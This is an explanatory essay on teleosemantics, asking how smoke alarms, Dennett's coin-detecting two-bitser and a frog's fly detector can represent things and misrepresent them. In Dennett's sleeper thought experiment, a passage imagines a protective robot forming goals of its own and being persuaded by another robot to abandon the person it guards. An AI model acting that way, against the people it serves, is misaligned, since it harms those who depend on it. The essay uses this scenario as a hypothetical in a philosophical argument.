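# What Simple Devices Represent: Content from Function, Without Beliefs or Intentions

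## Content, function and the levels at which a device can be described

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind and biology according to which what a state represents depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. Philosophers developed them mainly to explain perceptions and beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to animal calls, bee dances and quite possibly household gadgets.

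A smoke alarm is one of the simplest cases. When someone burns toast, particles change the reading in the alarm's sensor, the reading crosses a threshold, and the horn sounds, just as it would for a smouldering sofa. Nothing has gone wrong physically, yet people call it a false alarm. Since both soundings are effects of their causes, we need to explain why one of them is also an error.

The usual answer appeals to content, which is what a state represents. We specify a state's content by giving the condition under which the state is correct. For example, a belief that today is sunny is correct if and only if today is sunny. A state misrepresents when it occurs but its correctness condition does not hold. When toast sets off the alarm, the sounding is a misrepresentation if its content is *there is a fire here now*, but correct if its content is only *there are particles in the sensor*.

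The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) says a theory of content has to explain both why a state has any content at all and why it has this content rather than some other. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent would not represent anything either, which is why error gets so much attention. Teleosemanticists use "correct" descriptively, with no praise or blame, much as a doctor describes a kidney as malfunctioning without telling anyone what to do about it.

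### Why correlation leaves no room for error

On the crudest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. Cooking and shower steam can both cause a smoke alarm to sound. For *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) ran 120 cooking tests in a mock kitchen at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The food, which included toast, dark toast, bacon and hamburgers, was cooked until well done but did not catch fire. In the 60 tests with the range hood off, the ten models in the main row of alarms sounded in 7 to 52 per cent of tests, depending on the model. Two extra alarms closer to the cooking sounded in 83 and 93 per cent. Mensch says in NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* that "cooking is almost a fire".

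On the crude theory, then, the alarm's sounding represents *fire or toast or bacon or steam*. It is correct every time, because whatever sets it off is part of what it represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes it, she believes that a cat or a small fox is present, and she is right.

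An alarm's content cannot be the most frequent cause of its sound, because in a house with a bad toaster and no fires, that cause is toast. A stricter notion of correlation does not help either, because it leaves no room for error. Fred Dretske, a founder of the field, defined indication so that a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given the state and suitable background conditions, has a probability of one. An alarm set off by toast does not indicate fire by this definition, but it does not misindicate fire either, since nothing can indicate a condition that fails to hold. Dretske therefore proposed that a representation has the *function* of indicating something. This allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions.

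### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping noise. The two effects occur together so reliably that correlation can hardly distinguish them, but only the pumping explains why hearts still exist. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited hearts of the same kind, and the noise was a side effect. A part's selected-effect function is the effect that explains why selection kept or copied parts of that kind. Karen Neander's influential definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, identifies a part's function with whatever parts of its type did that raised the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Ruth Millikan's "proper function" is the best-known version of the idea.

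Because the definition bases function on the past, a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, and so it counts as malfunctioning. A thing also need not usually perform its function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

Various authors count learning and conditioning as selection, along with evolution over many generations, since these also retain some things because of their effects and discard others. An item can also have a derived function, which it gets from the mechanism that made it or from the purposes of its makers or users. The smoke alarm's function is derived, since alarms do not reproduce and evolve by natural selection.

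The heart's pumping leads to circulation, and circulation to survival, which raises the question of which effect is its function. Papineau, borrowing from Neander, takes a part's specific function to be the most immediate effect that it should have at the level of analysis where it appears as a single component. If oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may lie with the lungs, so circulating oxygen is not specific to the heart. By the same reasoning, an alarm that sounds at a real fire has performed its specific function even if everyone sleeps through it.

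Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined function differently. An analysis *A* may explain a capacity of a system *s* by the capacities of its parts. A part *x* then has the function of doing φ in *s*, relative to *A*, just in case *x* can do φ in *s* and *A* adequately explains the system's capacity partly by appeal to that fact. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. If some psychological capacity depended on the heart's regular thump, the heart would function as a noise-maker relative to an account of that capacity, and Cummins saw nothing odd in saying so.

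Cummins's notion of function does not depend on history. He thought it a mistake to cite what a heart does in order to explain why it is there, a bit like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. Selected-effect theories avoid this problem by citing what *earlier* hearts did. Cummins's notion seems better for working out how a device operates, but it is much less useful for saying when the device is wrong. On his definition a part must be capable of performing its function, so a sensor too corroded to respond to smoke no longer has the function of responding to it, and cannot fail at it. Cummins knew that people also use "function" to mean what a designer intended a thing to do, but he set that usage aside as unhelpful for the sciences of brains and organisms.

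Cummins-style functions are also relative to an analysis. A cook might rely on the smoke alarm to learn when the toast is done. In an account of how this kitchen gets its toast out in time, the sensor's function is to detect toast, so the breakfast alarm is a success. Some defenders of Cummins-style functions have tried to define malfunction as statistically unusual behaviour, but in that kitchen false alarms are the usual behaviour. Teleosemantics therefore takes its standard of correctness from selected-effect and derived functions.

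### The recipe

A function alone is not yet a content. Hearts have functions and represent nothing. What teleosemantics adds, following Millikan, is a state that stands between two mechanisms: a producer, which makes the state, and a consumer, whose behaviour the state guides. Papineau puts the resulting theory in a schema. A consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve some end E. Let C be the condition that ensures that B brings about E. Then R represents C. As a procedure, it has four steps, given here with the smoke alarm beside each:

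1. Find the producer. In the alarm, this is the sensing chamber together with the circuit that compares its reading with a threshold.
2. Find the consumer. For the sound, it is the household, who get up and get out.
3. Find the effect that explains why the consumer still behaves in this way. People go on heeding alarms, and buying them, because getting out early saves them from fires.
4. Find the condition under which the behaviour has that effect. Getting out saves people from a fire only if there is one.

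So the alarm's sounding has the content *there is a fire here now*, and when burnt toast sets it off, it misrepresents. The "here" and "now" come from Millikan's treatment of a natural alarm, the tail splash a beaver makes to send other beavers diving for cover. The place and time of the splash are part of the signal and correspond to the place and time of the danger.

Step 2 does not require people to understand the sound, because the recipe works just as well if the household is replaced by a fire door that swings shut when the alarm goes off. Papineau makes the general point that, on this theory, a consumer interprets a state just by acting in a way that suits some condition, and need not have a further thought. If interpretation always required another thought, that thought would also need interpreting, and so on without end.

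The fourth step must exclude background conditions. An escape also depends on a door that opens and on air to breathe, but these should not be part of the content. One common repair admits only conditions that are specific to the state, which excludes the door because it works just as well when the alarm is silent. Lucky successes also complicate this step. Suppose the toast alarm gets everyone out of the house minutes before a gas explosion. The sounding was still false, because it did not save them in the way that explains why people heed alarms.

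A signal's content does not depend on how often the signal is right. Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He imagines, without claiming it is true, that most "eagle" calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. An unnecessary glance upwards does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal, so a monkey that is quick to call can be well designed. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up only helps when there is an eagle. Smoke alarms fit the same pattern.

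The people who set the rules for alarms reason in a similar way. In NIST's article, Mensch describes alerting people to a real fire as an alarm's "main job". Since June 2024, new alarms in the United States have had to pass a nuisance test. UL Standards & Engagement's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217* describes the test, in which frozen hamburger patties cook under a broiler ten feet away and the alarm must stay silent until the smoke reaches a set density. Past that density, the alarm may sound at a hamburger and still pass. An alarm can therefore misrepresent while every part of it works to specification, as often happens with burnt toast. The test also measures smoke, while the alarm's job concerns fire. This is a small example of a problem for the whole theory, which is that one state can have rival contents.

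### Three stances, two levels

An alarm can be described in several ways, one of which is by what it is for. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of describing a device, which he called stances, by asking how one might predict the moves of a chess computer.

To take the physical stance is to predict what an object will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. This is how one knows that an alarm with a flat battery will stay silent, and Dennett held that one can predict a breakdown only from this stance. One could also trace the effects of the toast particles through to the horn, but one could not tell from that account alone that the alarm had sounded by mistake.

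From the design stance, one assumes that the system, or each of its parts, will do what it is designed or selected to do, and ignores what it is made of. Millikan's example in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* is a smoke alarm. Knowing only that the thing over her head is a smoke alarm, she can predict that smoke will set it off. She points out that such predictions can start from very general or very detailed knowledge of a design. Someone who knows about the alarm's sensor and its threshold will expect burnt toast to set it off, but someone who knows only that the device should warn of fires will not. To call the sounding an *error*, one needs to know both how the alarm works and what it is for.

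The intentional stance goes further. It credits the system with beliefs and desires and assumes that it will act rationally on them. One could say that the alarm believes there is a fire and wants everybody out. For the chess computers of 1971 this was already the practical way to predict a move, because the programs had grown too complex for even their designers to follow. Dennett recommended the stance where there is reason to assume a good design and the other two kinds of prediction are impractical. With a smoke alarm they are perfectly practical, and the talk of belief adds nothing to the forecast. (Which of the two stances is more basic is a matter of dispute: Dennett says the intentional, Millikan the design stance.)

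Dennett had drawn another distinction in 1969, between the personal level of explanation, which deals with whole people and what they think, feel and do, and the subpersonal level, which deals with the parts and mechanisms inside them. Zoe Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, stresses that Dennett counted both levels as psychological. Critics objected that it is a fallacy to say that a part of the brain discriminates or remembers, and that positing little agents inside an intelligent agent does not explain its intelligence. Dennett answered that the inner agents get simpler at each level down, until there is no need to credit them with mental states.

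In the toast example, "Ana ran downstairs because she thought the house was on fire" is a personal-level explanation. "The reading crossed the threshold and closed the circuit to the horn" describes a mechanism, which can be called subpersonal only loosely because the circuit isn't part of a person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many cognitive scientists use "person" for any individual or cognitive system, and speak of personal-level capacities in a rat or an artificial intelligence. It is doubtful that a smoke alarm would qualify even in this broad sense, because its states have almost nothing to be integrated with.

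A state may have content even when no one believes that content. Early stages of human vision detect edges, and on Papineau's account they represent edges because later stages use their output in ways that suit edges. Drayson observes that people nonetheless have no beliefs about the mathematics that turns light intensities into edges. Scientists thus assign contents to states inside people, and teleosemantics can assign those states correctness conditions, although the person does not believe those contents. This does not show that the alarm's states are of the same sort. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) argues that the distinction sorts descriptions, not the states described, and that it should not presuppose any contested theory of mind. Calling a description subpersonal leaves open whether the state represents anything.

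The design stance alone can supply content if the facts about what designers, selection or training shaped a device to do settle what its states represent and when they are in error, without appeal to beliefs and desires. For the smoke alarm, these facts give a plausible answer, but they include the purposes of people who already have thoughts about fires. The alarm's content may therefore be derived from those purposes rather than original to the alarm.

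## A coin detector: content fixed by designers and users

A coin detector shows more clearly than a smoke alarm how content can depend on people's purposes, because its owner can put it to a new use without altering any of its parts. Dennett's "two-bitser", named after the slang for a quarter, is an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. When a quarter drops in, the device normally goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the customer gets a drink. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explains that he wanted a mechanism so simple that nobody would argue about how to describe it.

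While the machine is in the United States, Q represents *there is a US quarter here now*. Q misrepresents when the object in the slot is a slug, a metal disc passed off as a coin. The device also sometimes rejects a real quarter. That is also a mistake, but it counts as misrepresentation only if the rejecting state has its own content, such as *this is not a quarter*.

Dennett imagines objects of some kind K that, like quarters, reliably put the device into Q by physical law. Those laws therefore don't determine whether Q represents *quarter* or *quarter or K*, and so whether accepting a K is an error. He concludes that only the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the machine make it a quarter detector. The recipe for the smoke alarm gives the same result. The sensor is the producer, and the mechanism that releases the drinks is the consumer. Owners keep such mechanisms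 because selling drinks for quarters makes money, and releasing a drink makes money only if the coin is a quarter.

If objects of kind K became common, owners would want better sensors. While they are rare, losing an occasional drink costs less than a better sensor. Dennett grants that one could describe all this in physical terms without mentioning error, but he thinks talk of error helps us understand things like why the designs improve.

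### The same machine in Panama

American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the stock they used for US quarters. The two coins carry different designs, but they match in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so standard vending machines cannot tell them apart. Dennett supposes that a two-bitser ends up on a soft-drink machine in Panama, where quarter-balboas are the right coins. Its mechanism does not change, whether the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder picks it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas or it gets there by accident.

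| Situation | What the accepting state represents | What counts as an error | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States, built for quarters | A US quarter is here now | Accepting slugs, objects of kind K or quarter-balboas | (starting point) |
| In Panama, chosen by the franchise holder | A quarter-balboa is here now | Accepting slugs, objects of kind K or US quarters | The job for which someone selected it |
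| In Panama by accident, first coin | Nothing, on Dennett's view | Nothing | Only its location |
| In Panama by accident, after people see its use and adopt it | A quarter-balboa is here now | Accepting slugs, objects of kind K or US quarters | Its users' purposes |

Dennett also imagines that the machine has a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of American service and which nobody resets. He thinks the first balboa is still a correct detection, and not just one more "quarter", provided that the franchise holder chose the machine for its new job.

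The verdict on the accidental arrival is less convincing. A smoke alarm that ends up in the wrong country by accident is still a smoke alarm, and if a two-bitser reaches Panama by mistake, its makers still built it to detect quarters. One could equally say that the first balboa makes the machine falsely register *US quarter*. Dennett raises this possibility himself, as an error of nostalgia, but he treats the choice as a question of how best to describe the machine and doesn't think a hidden fact would decide the matter.

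The example also works only if the owner has no use for American money. In the real Panama, US coins circulate alongside the balboa. An owner who could bank either coin would have no reason to count accepting a US quarter as a mistake, and the accepting state would then represent *a quarter or a quarter-balboa*. This "or" is harmless because it comes from what the owner wants, not from whatever triggers the sensor.

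### How artefacts get their functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* discusses the standard philosophical definition of an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally for some purpose. The natural further claim, that the maker's purpose is the artefact's function, fits the two-bitser in Ohio but not in Panama, where the franchise holder did not make the device. The entry also describes a shell that someone brings home from the beach and uses as a paperweight. Nobody made the shell to hold down paper, and it is hard to say whether washing or polishing it would make it an artefact.

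Current use alone doesn't determine a device's function either. A broken two-bitser used as a doorstop is still a broken coin detector. Preston, in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, separates a thing's proper function, what it is for, from its system function, a use it happens to serve. She also observes that it is hard to show that any particular person's intentions are necessary for an artefact's function, even though there would be no artefacts without designers, makers and users in general. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects both the view that makers' intentions fix function and the view that current use does, and favours a historical account like Millikan's.

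Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, attributes proper functions to new inventions as well as to copied parts such as hearts. An item has a derived proper function F, roughly, if an earlier device with the function F produced it, and that device normally performs F by making items of this sort. On Millikan's theory, a person's intention is itself a device whose function is to bring about what the person intends. An engineer who intends to sort quarters from slugs carries out that intention by getting a sorter built, so the sorter has the function of sorting quarters from slugs even if it is the first of its kind.

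A coin detector, like a damaged heart, has its function even if it doesn't work. Millikan points out that a can opener built on an entirely new principle may resemble no earlier can opener and fail to open a single can, yet still be a can opener. Resemblance isn't enough to give something a function, since a piece of driftwood can have the exact shape of an oar without being one.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the definition more exactly. Suppose a producer *m* has two functions, F1 and F2, and performs F2 by first performing F1. If *m* makes an item *m\** in roughly the way such producers normally perform F1, then F2 is a derived function of *m\**. Roloff mainly illustrates this with the waggle dance, which a honeybee uses to direct others to nectar. The mechanism that produces the dance has the function of making it match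 the nectar's location and thereby sending other bees there. If the nectar lies to the southeast, the dance has the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no earlier dance did. For the coin detector, *m* is the engineer's intention, F1 is getting a device built, and F2 is getting quarters sorted.

The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that derived functions look like an ad hoc addition to rescue a theory that otherwise gives functions only to things with a history of reproduction. Roloff replies that nothing has been added, because the bee's mechanism was always selected for producing dances that match the nectar's location, wherever that is, and the function of today's dance follows from that and the location of today's nectar. This seems right for bees. It works for the engineer only if intentions have the kind of functions Millikan gives them, which is a much bigger claim.

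A factory-made two-bitser can have one function as a copy of earlier machines and another, derived function from its owner's plan. In Panama these conflict. Manufacturers keep copying the model because earlier machines accepted quarters, but the franchise holder keeps this one because it accepts balboas. Accepting a balboa is therefore a mistake according to the machine's function as a copy, but not according to its owner's plan. The recipe supports the owner's reading, because it assigns content based on what explains why the consumer still responds to the state as it does, and the drinks mechanism now sells drinks for balboas.

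### Is the content only on loan?

When Dennett brought up the coin detector in a discussion of misrepresentation, the philosopher Jerry Fodor immediately answered that the case was irrelevant because such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it is derived when a thing has it only because of someone else's purposes or interpretation. An encyclopedia, for example, is about thousands of things only because people write and read it. Fodor thought that human thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that they are about things in their own right.

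Fodor was siding with John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He regards such remarks as metaphors that prove nothing about doors. He holds that computers, too, have no intentionality beyond what is in the minds of the people who program and use them. His main target is the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands stories. One can agree with him about understanding and still hold that Q has a content, since that doesn't require the two-bitser to understand coins.

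Dretske had a different reason for setting artefacts aside. In an example of his that Feser (2010) summarises, a short circuit rings a doorbell. The ringing is false because the bell's function is to indicate that someone is pressing the button. Dretske called this an assigned function, because the bell has it only because people gave it one. He thought that assigned functions could not help to explain where meaning comes from, since people must already have beliefs and purposes to assign them.

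He therefore looked for natural functions, which a state has regardless of what anyone thinks or intends. He thought biological need was their most plausible source, according to Feser. One of his examples was a marine bacterium whose internal magnetic sensor guides it away from toxic surface water. Nobody assigned the sensor this function, and the bacterium will die if the sensor goes wrong.

Dretske makes another complaint about machines in a 1985 passage that Beckermann quotes. He grants that machines, like dogs trained to find marijuana, respond to meaningful signs, but he denies that the meaning of the signs explains the response. In the two-bitser, an electrical state releases the drink, and would do so even if it meant nothing. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske likewise requires symbols to have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them.

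In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske allowed that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but only by learning, and that it could not have any when it was first made. For example, a robot might have a sensor that becomes active near power sockets but at first controls nothing. Over many trials, moving forward while the sensor is active leads to a recharge, and the robot's learning mechanism connects the sensor to the wheels. The sensor now drives the wheels *because* it indicated sockets, and no engineer gave it that function. If this is right, what the sensor's state indicates helps to explain the robot's behaviour, as Dretske wanted.

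Fodor objected that Dretske's account allows misrepresentation only after learning has finished, and doubted that there is any principled moment at which it finishes. The account also gives no content to innate states, which Dretske accepted because he did not believe in innate concepts or beliefs. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that the appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. Dennett objected that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state a natural function, then trial and error over the history of a species should too. Most teleosemanticists agree with him, and some extend the idea to the training of artificial networks.

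### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's main reply was that if the coin detector's content is derived, then so is ours. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. Even at a good site, a fixed installation might end up in the way of a new motorway, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

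You will be unconscious, so the robot has to run itself. It must find energy, recognise danger and make plans, and if other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete and bargain with their robots. It will also form goals that you never thought of, some of which may be foolish. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you. The principle that an artefact has only the meaning its makers lend it implies that none of this robot's meaning is original, and that its planning is only "as if" planning on your behalf.

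Dennett then points out that biologists tell a similar story about us. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot look after themselves from moment to moment, and the organisms that carry them have interests that may conflict with theirs. If being built to protect something else makes the robot's content derived, it makes human content derived too. Dennett accepts this, and says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

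If all our content is derived from something else, it may seem that it must have an original source. Dennett says that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, even though selection represents nothing. Selection keeps some designs because of what they do, so there are reasons for those designs that nobody ever thought of. One objection is that an engineer has foresight and selection has none. Dennett answers that this is a difference of degree, since some engineers are unimaginative and habitually use whatever solution occurs to them.

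He draws two conclusions about people. The first is that we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean, since content can change with circumstances outside us, as it does for the machine in Panama. The second is that where the facts about function do not decide between two contents, no deeper fact decides between them. He imagines a man called Jones, who is carried off to a planet with "schmorses", animals that look just like horses. Jones sees one. Does he falsely believe that it is a horse, or truly believe that it is a schmorse? Fodor, Searle and Dretske would say that there must be an answer, even if we can't find it. Dennett thinks that there may be none, just as there may be none for the two-bitser's first coin. (The frog that snaps at lead pellets, which the next section takes up, is the best-known natural case.)

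Dennett thinks that knowing what a maker intended doesn't settle what an artefact is for. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch, for example, and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Millikan agrees with Dennett about the machine in Panama, but thinks he allows too much freedom of interpretation, which she traces to his treating the intentional stance as basic.

Searle can avoid this argument in a way that Dretske can't. He allows that artefacts could have original intentionality, and says plainly that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. For him, original intentionality depends on what a thing is physically able to do, not on whether an engineer or natural selection put it together. On his view, then, the robot's long record of usefulness proves nothing either way about whether it has original intentionality. But he has to say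 which causal powers matter, and he leaves that to future research. The argument is harder for Dretske to answer because he bases content on functions, so he has to explain why functions that come from selection or learning are better than ones that come from engineers.

### Can selection lend meaning?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that Dennett's comparison rests on a mistake about how selection works. Human intentionality is derived in the way a computer's is only if selection explains it in the way a programmer's design explains the computer's, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it does.

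The philosopher Elliott Sober gives this example. Suppose a useful trait arises by mutation in a female animal, and her brother, who lacks it, dies young. Her daughter inherits the trait. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and she would have it even if her uncle had lived. Selection only removes animals, so it does not seem to explain the traits of those that remain. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain them when its effects accumulate over many generations. Nanay concludes that Dennett relies on a controversial claim. Selected-effect functions require only the weaker claim that selection explains why a kind of part has persisted in a population, and Sober's example does little to undermine that.

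The other reason concerns what makes two parts the same kind of part. Someone designed this corkscrew to open bottles, so this corkscrew has the function of opening bottles. With hearts there is an extra step. Selection favoured my *ancestors'* hearts for pumping, which gives my heart the function of pumping only if mine is a part of the same kind. Nanay considers three ways of establishing this and rejects them all:

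- Hearts might be the parts whose function is to pump, but this is circular, since function is what we are trying to explain.
- Hearts might share a shape or structure, but fish hearts differ from mammal hearts, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Hearts might share a line of descent, but an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share one too, and they are different kinds of part. Counting only *recent* ancestors would help, but to decide how recent, we would have to ask when the function changed, and so we are back in the circle.

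The third option is better than Nanay allows. We can trace a line of copied parts back in time and ask what each generation did that led to further copies. We can answer this question about past causes without first knowing the function of the part in front of us. The objection would also prove too much, because it would rule out the heart's selected-effect function of pumping as well as Dennett's parallel between people and computers. Nanay says he has not shown that computers cannot think, or that their intentionality is different from ours.

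Nanay also mentions the simpler difference that a programmer has a plan before there is a program, while selection never has one. He doesn't think Dennett needs to worry about this, but it affects what "derived" can mean. The engineer who designs a two-bitser can already think about quarters, and Q is about quarters partly because of that thought, whereas selection involves no thought. If "derived" means borrowed from something that already has content, the coin detector's content is derived and a person's is not. If it only means that content depends on a history of design or selection, then both are derived on any teleosemantic theory. Dennett's argument supports the claim that both are derived in this second sense, which is enough to show that we can't tell what a state represents by looking inside the person or the machine. It doesn't show that a shopping list in the head is just like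 one on paper, because the paper list gets its meaning from someone who could already think about milk.

The machine can still be wrong. An encyclopedia that gives the wrong date for a battle is in error, although it has no beliefs about the battle, and Searle and Fodor could accept this without changing their views. Similarly, a two-bitser in Ohio makes a mistake when it releases a drink for a slug, because its owner keeps it to sell drinks for quarters. We can explain the mistake by the owner's beliefs and desires, without attributing any to the machine.

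## The frog's fly detector: content fixed by natural selection

No one intended a frog's eye to detect flies, so if a state in a frog's brain can be wrong, people's purposes don't explain why. Selected-effect functions are supposed to explain it instead. Philosophers have been testing that claim on the frog for more than thirty years and still disagree about what the frog's eye is supposed to detect.

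### What makes a frog snap

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported recordings from single nerve fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. They found several kinds of fibre, each responding to a different pattern, such as a moving edge or a general dimming of the light. One kind, which they called convexity detectors, fired when a small dark object entered the fibre's patch of the visual field and moved about there. When they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, these fibres did not fire. The fibres fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. Lettvin and his colleagues remarked that one could hardly better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach.

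The frog's behaviour fits these recordings. It will starve among dead flies because they don't move. It will also snap at almost any moving object of the right size, including lead pellets, and may become too heavy to float if it swallows enough of them.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, gives a simplified account. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system responds with a state, X, whose physical features depend on the speck's position and speed. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue catches the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, so the frog gets a meal and is more likely to live and breed. In the recipe's terms, the visual system is X's producer, and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue is its consumer.

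X could have any of these contents:

- *there is a small, dark, moving thing here now*
- *there is a fly here now*
- *there is frog food here now*
- *there is a fly or a pellet here now*

When a pellet sets off the tongue, X is correct on the first and last of these and a misrepresentation on the other two.

### Why the past does not choose

The disjunction problem arises here too. If X represented whatever causes it, X would mean *fly or pellet*, and snapping at a pellet would not be a mistake. Teleosemantics seems to solve this easily, because catching pellets never fed the frog's ancestors and so does not explain why frogs have X.

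Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot fix X's content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he assumed for the sake of argument that in the frog's natural surroundings all flies were small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things were flies. Every snap at a fly was then also a snap at a small, dark, moving thing, and if one was good for the frog, so was the other. We can therefore describe the eye's function as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. But if X's content depends on which description we choose, biology has not explained it.

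The problem remains even if the two properties only *usually* go together. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows this with a formula for what a detector contributes to fitness. Let *F* be the thing it supposedly detects, let *P* stand for probability, and let *w* be the value to the animal of each kind of outcome. Then the detector's contribution is:

*P(F)* × [*P(on|F)* *w(on|F)* + *P(off|F)* *w(off|F)*] + *P(not F)* × [*P(on|not F)* *w(on|not F)* + *P(off|not F)* *w(off|not F)*]

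Suppose that over 200 occasions a frog meets an insect on 80, a drifting seed on 20, and nothing on the other 100. The insects and seeds are all small, dark and moving, and the frog snaps at every one. It gains 10 units from each insect and loses 1 on each wasted snap.

| X described as a detector of | Hits | False alarms | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 80, worth 10 each | 20, costing 1 each | 780 |
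| Small, dark, moving things | 100, worth 7.8 each on average | None | 780 |

Both descriptions give a contribution of 3.9 units per occasion. Changing the description moves the seeds from one column to another, but the frog eats the same meals and leaves the same number of descendants. Natural selection depends on the total, so we can't use the total to decide which description is right.

One might reply that selection depends on causes and not just on totals. Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy containing balls of various sizes and holes that only the smallest can pass through. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. This distinction excludes properties that played no causal role, but both main candidates for what the frog's detector represents played one. Ancestral frogs caught flies because the flies were small, dark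 and moving, and benefited because the flies were nutritious.

Sober's distinction doesn't obviously rule out *fly or pellet* either, since a frog that catches a fly has also caught a fly or a pellet. But Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out that the same reasoning would allow *fly or flying pig*. He follows Kim Sterelny in treating this as the general problem of telling natural properties from constructed ones, which theories of content shouldn't have to solve alone. That seems fair, because any explanation that cites a property has a rival that cites the property "or" something that never occurred.

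Artiga divides the remaining indeterminacy into two problems. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns different events along the causal path to X, such as the fly's passing and the pattern of light on the retina. Vertical indeterminacy concerns different properties of the same event, such as the fly's being small, being nutritious and being a fly. Dretske's example of bacteria with internal magnets raises the horizontal problem. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up into water whose oxygen kills them. This is an error if the internal magnet's function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

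### Frog food

Millikan starts from the consumer of X, the tongue mechanism, whose function is to feed the frog. When it did so in the past, and so helped such mechanisms survive, X corresponded to the presence of something the frog could eat. Snapping at an equally small, dark piece of lead would not have fed the frog. Martínez quotes Millikan's 1991 conclusion: "So the firing means frog food." This is consumer-based teleosemantics, which takes a state's content from what its consumer needs to succeed.

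Her answer counts the frog's response to a pellet as an error, as most people would want. It also handles horizontal indeterminacy well, because a frog cannot live on light patterns. However, success depends on more than food. Snapping at a fly would do the frog no good if the fly carried a disease or a crow were standing next to it. Neander objected that X would therefore have to mean something like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on.

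Millikan replied with the example of the male hoverfly, which darts after passing females. The chase can lead to offspring only if the female is fertile, but Millikan denied that fertility is part of what the male's detector represents. The mechanism that produces a representation must have the function of making states that correspond to their content, which requires some sensitivity to signs of that content, and nothing in the male's visual system is sensitive to signs of fertility.

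Martínez answers that a detector can carry information about fertile females even if it cannot distinguish them from infertile ones. Suppose a female passes on one occasion in ten, and the detector fires for 90 per cent of females, fertile or not, and on 5 per cent of other occasions. It fires on 13.5 per cent of occasions overall, but on 90 per cent of those with a fertile female. Its firing therefore raises the probability that a fertile female is present. The connection is not accidental, because most females are fertile for stable biological reasons. In correspondence with Martínez, Millikan suggested that she could accept *fertile female* as the content and go no further. Martínez thinks the same reasoning leads to *fertile female who will not be eaten before she breeds*.

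Millikan had a more specific test in mind. Once we know that the passing insect is a female, the detector's firing doesn't make it any more likely that she is fertile, so fertility is not part of the content. But the same test seems to rule out *food*, Millikan's own answer about the frog. Once we know that a small, dark, moving thing is there, the firing of X doesn't make it any more likely that the thing is food.

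Paul Pietroski raises a different worry with his story of the kimu, creatures that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, it would eagerly join them. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the state is about red. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the other answer, and says that what a state represents need not be what causes it. She points out that a tortoise can't see that something is nutritious, but can surely think that there is food this way.

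### Small, dark and moving

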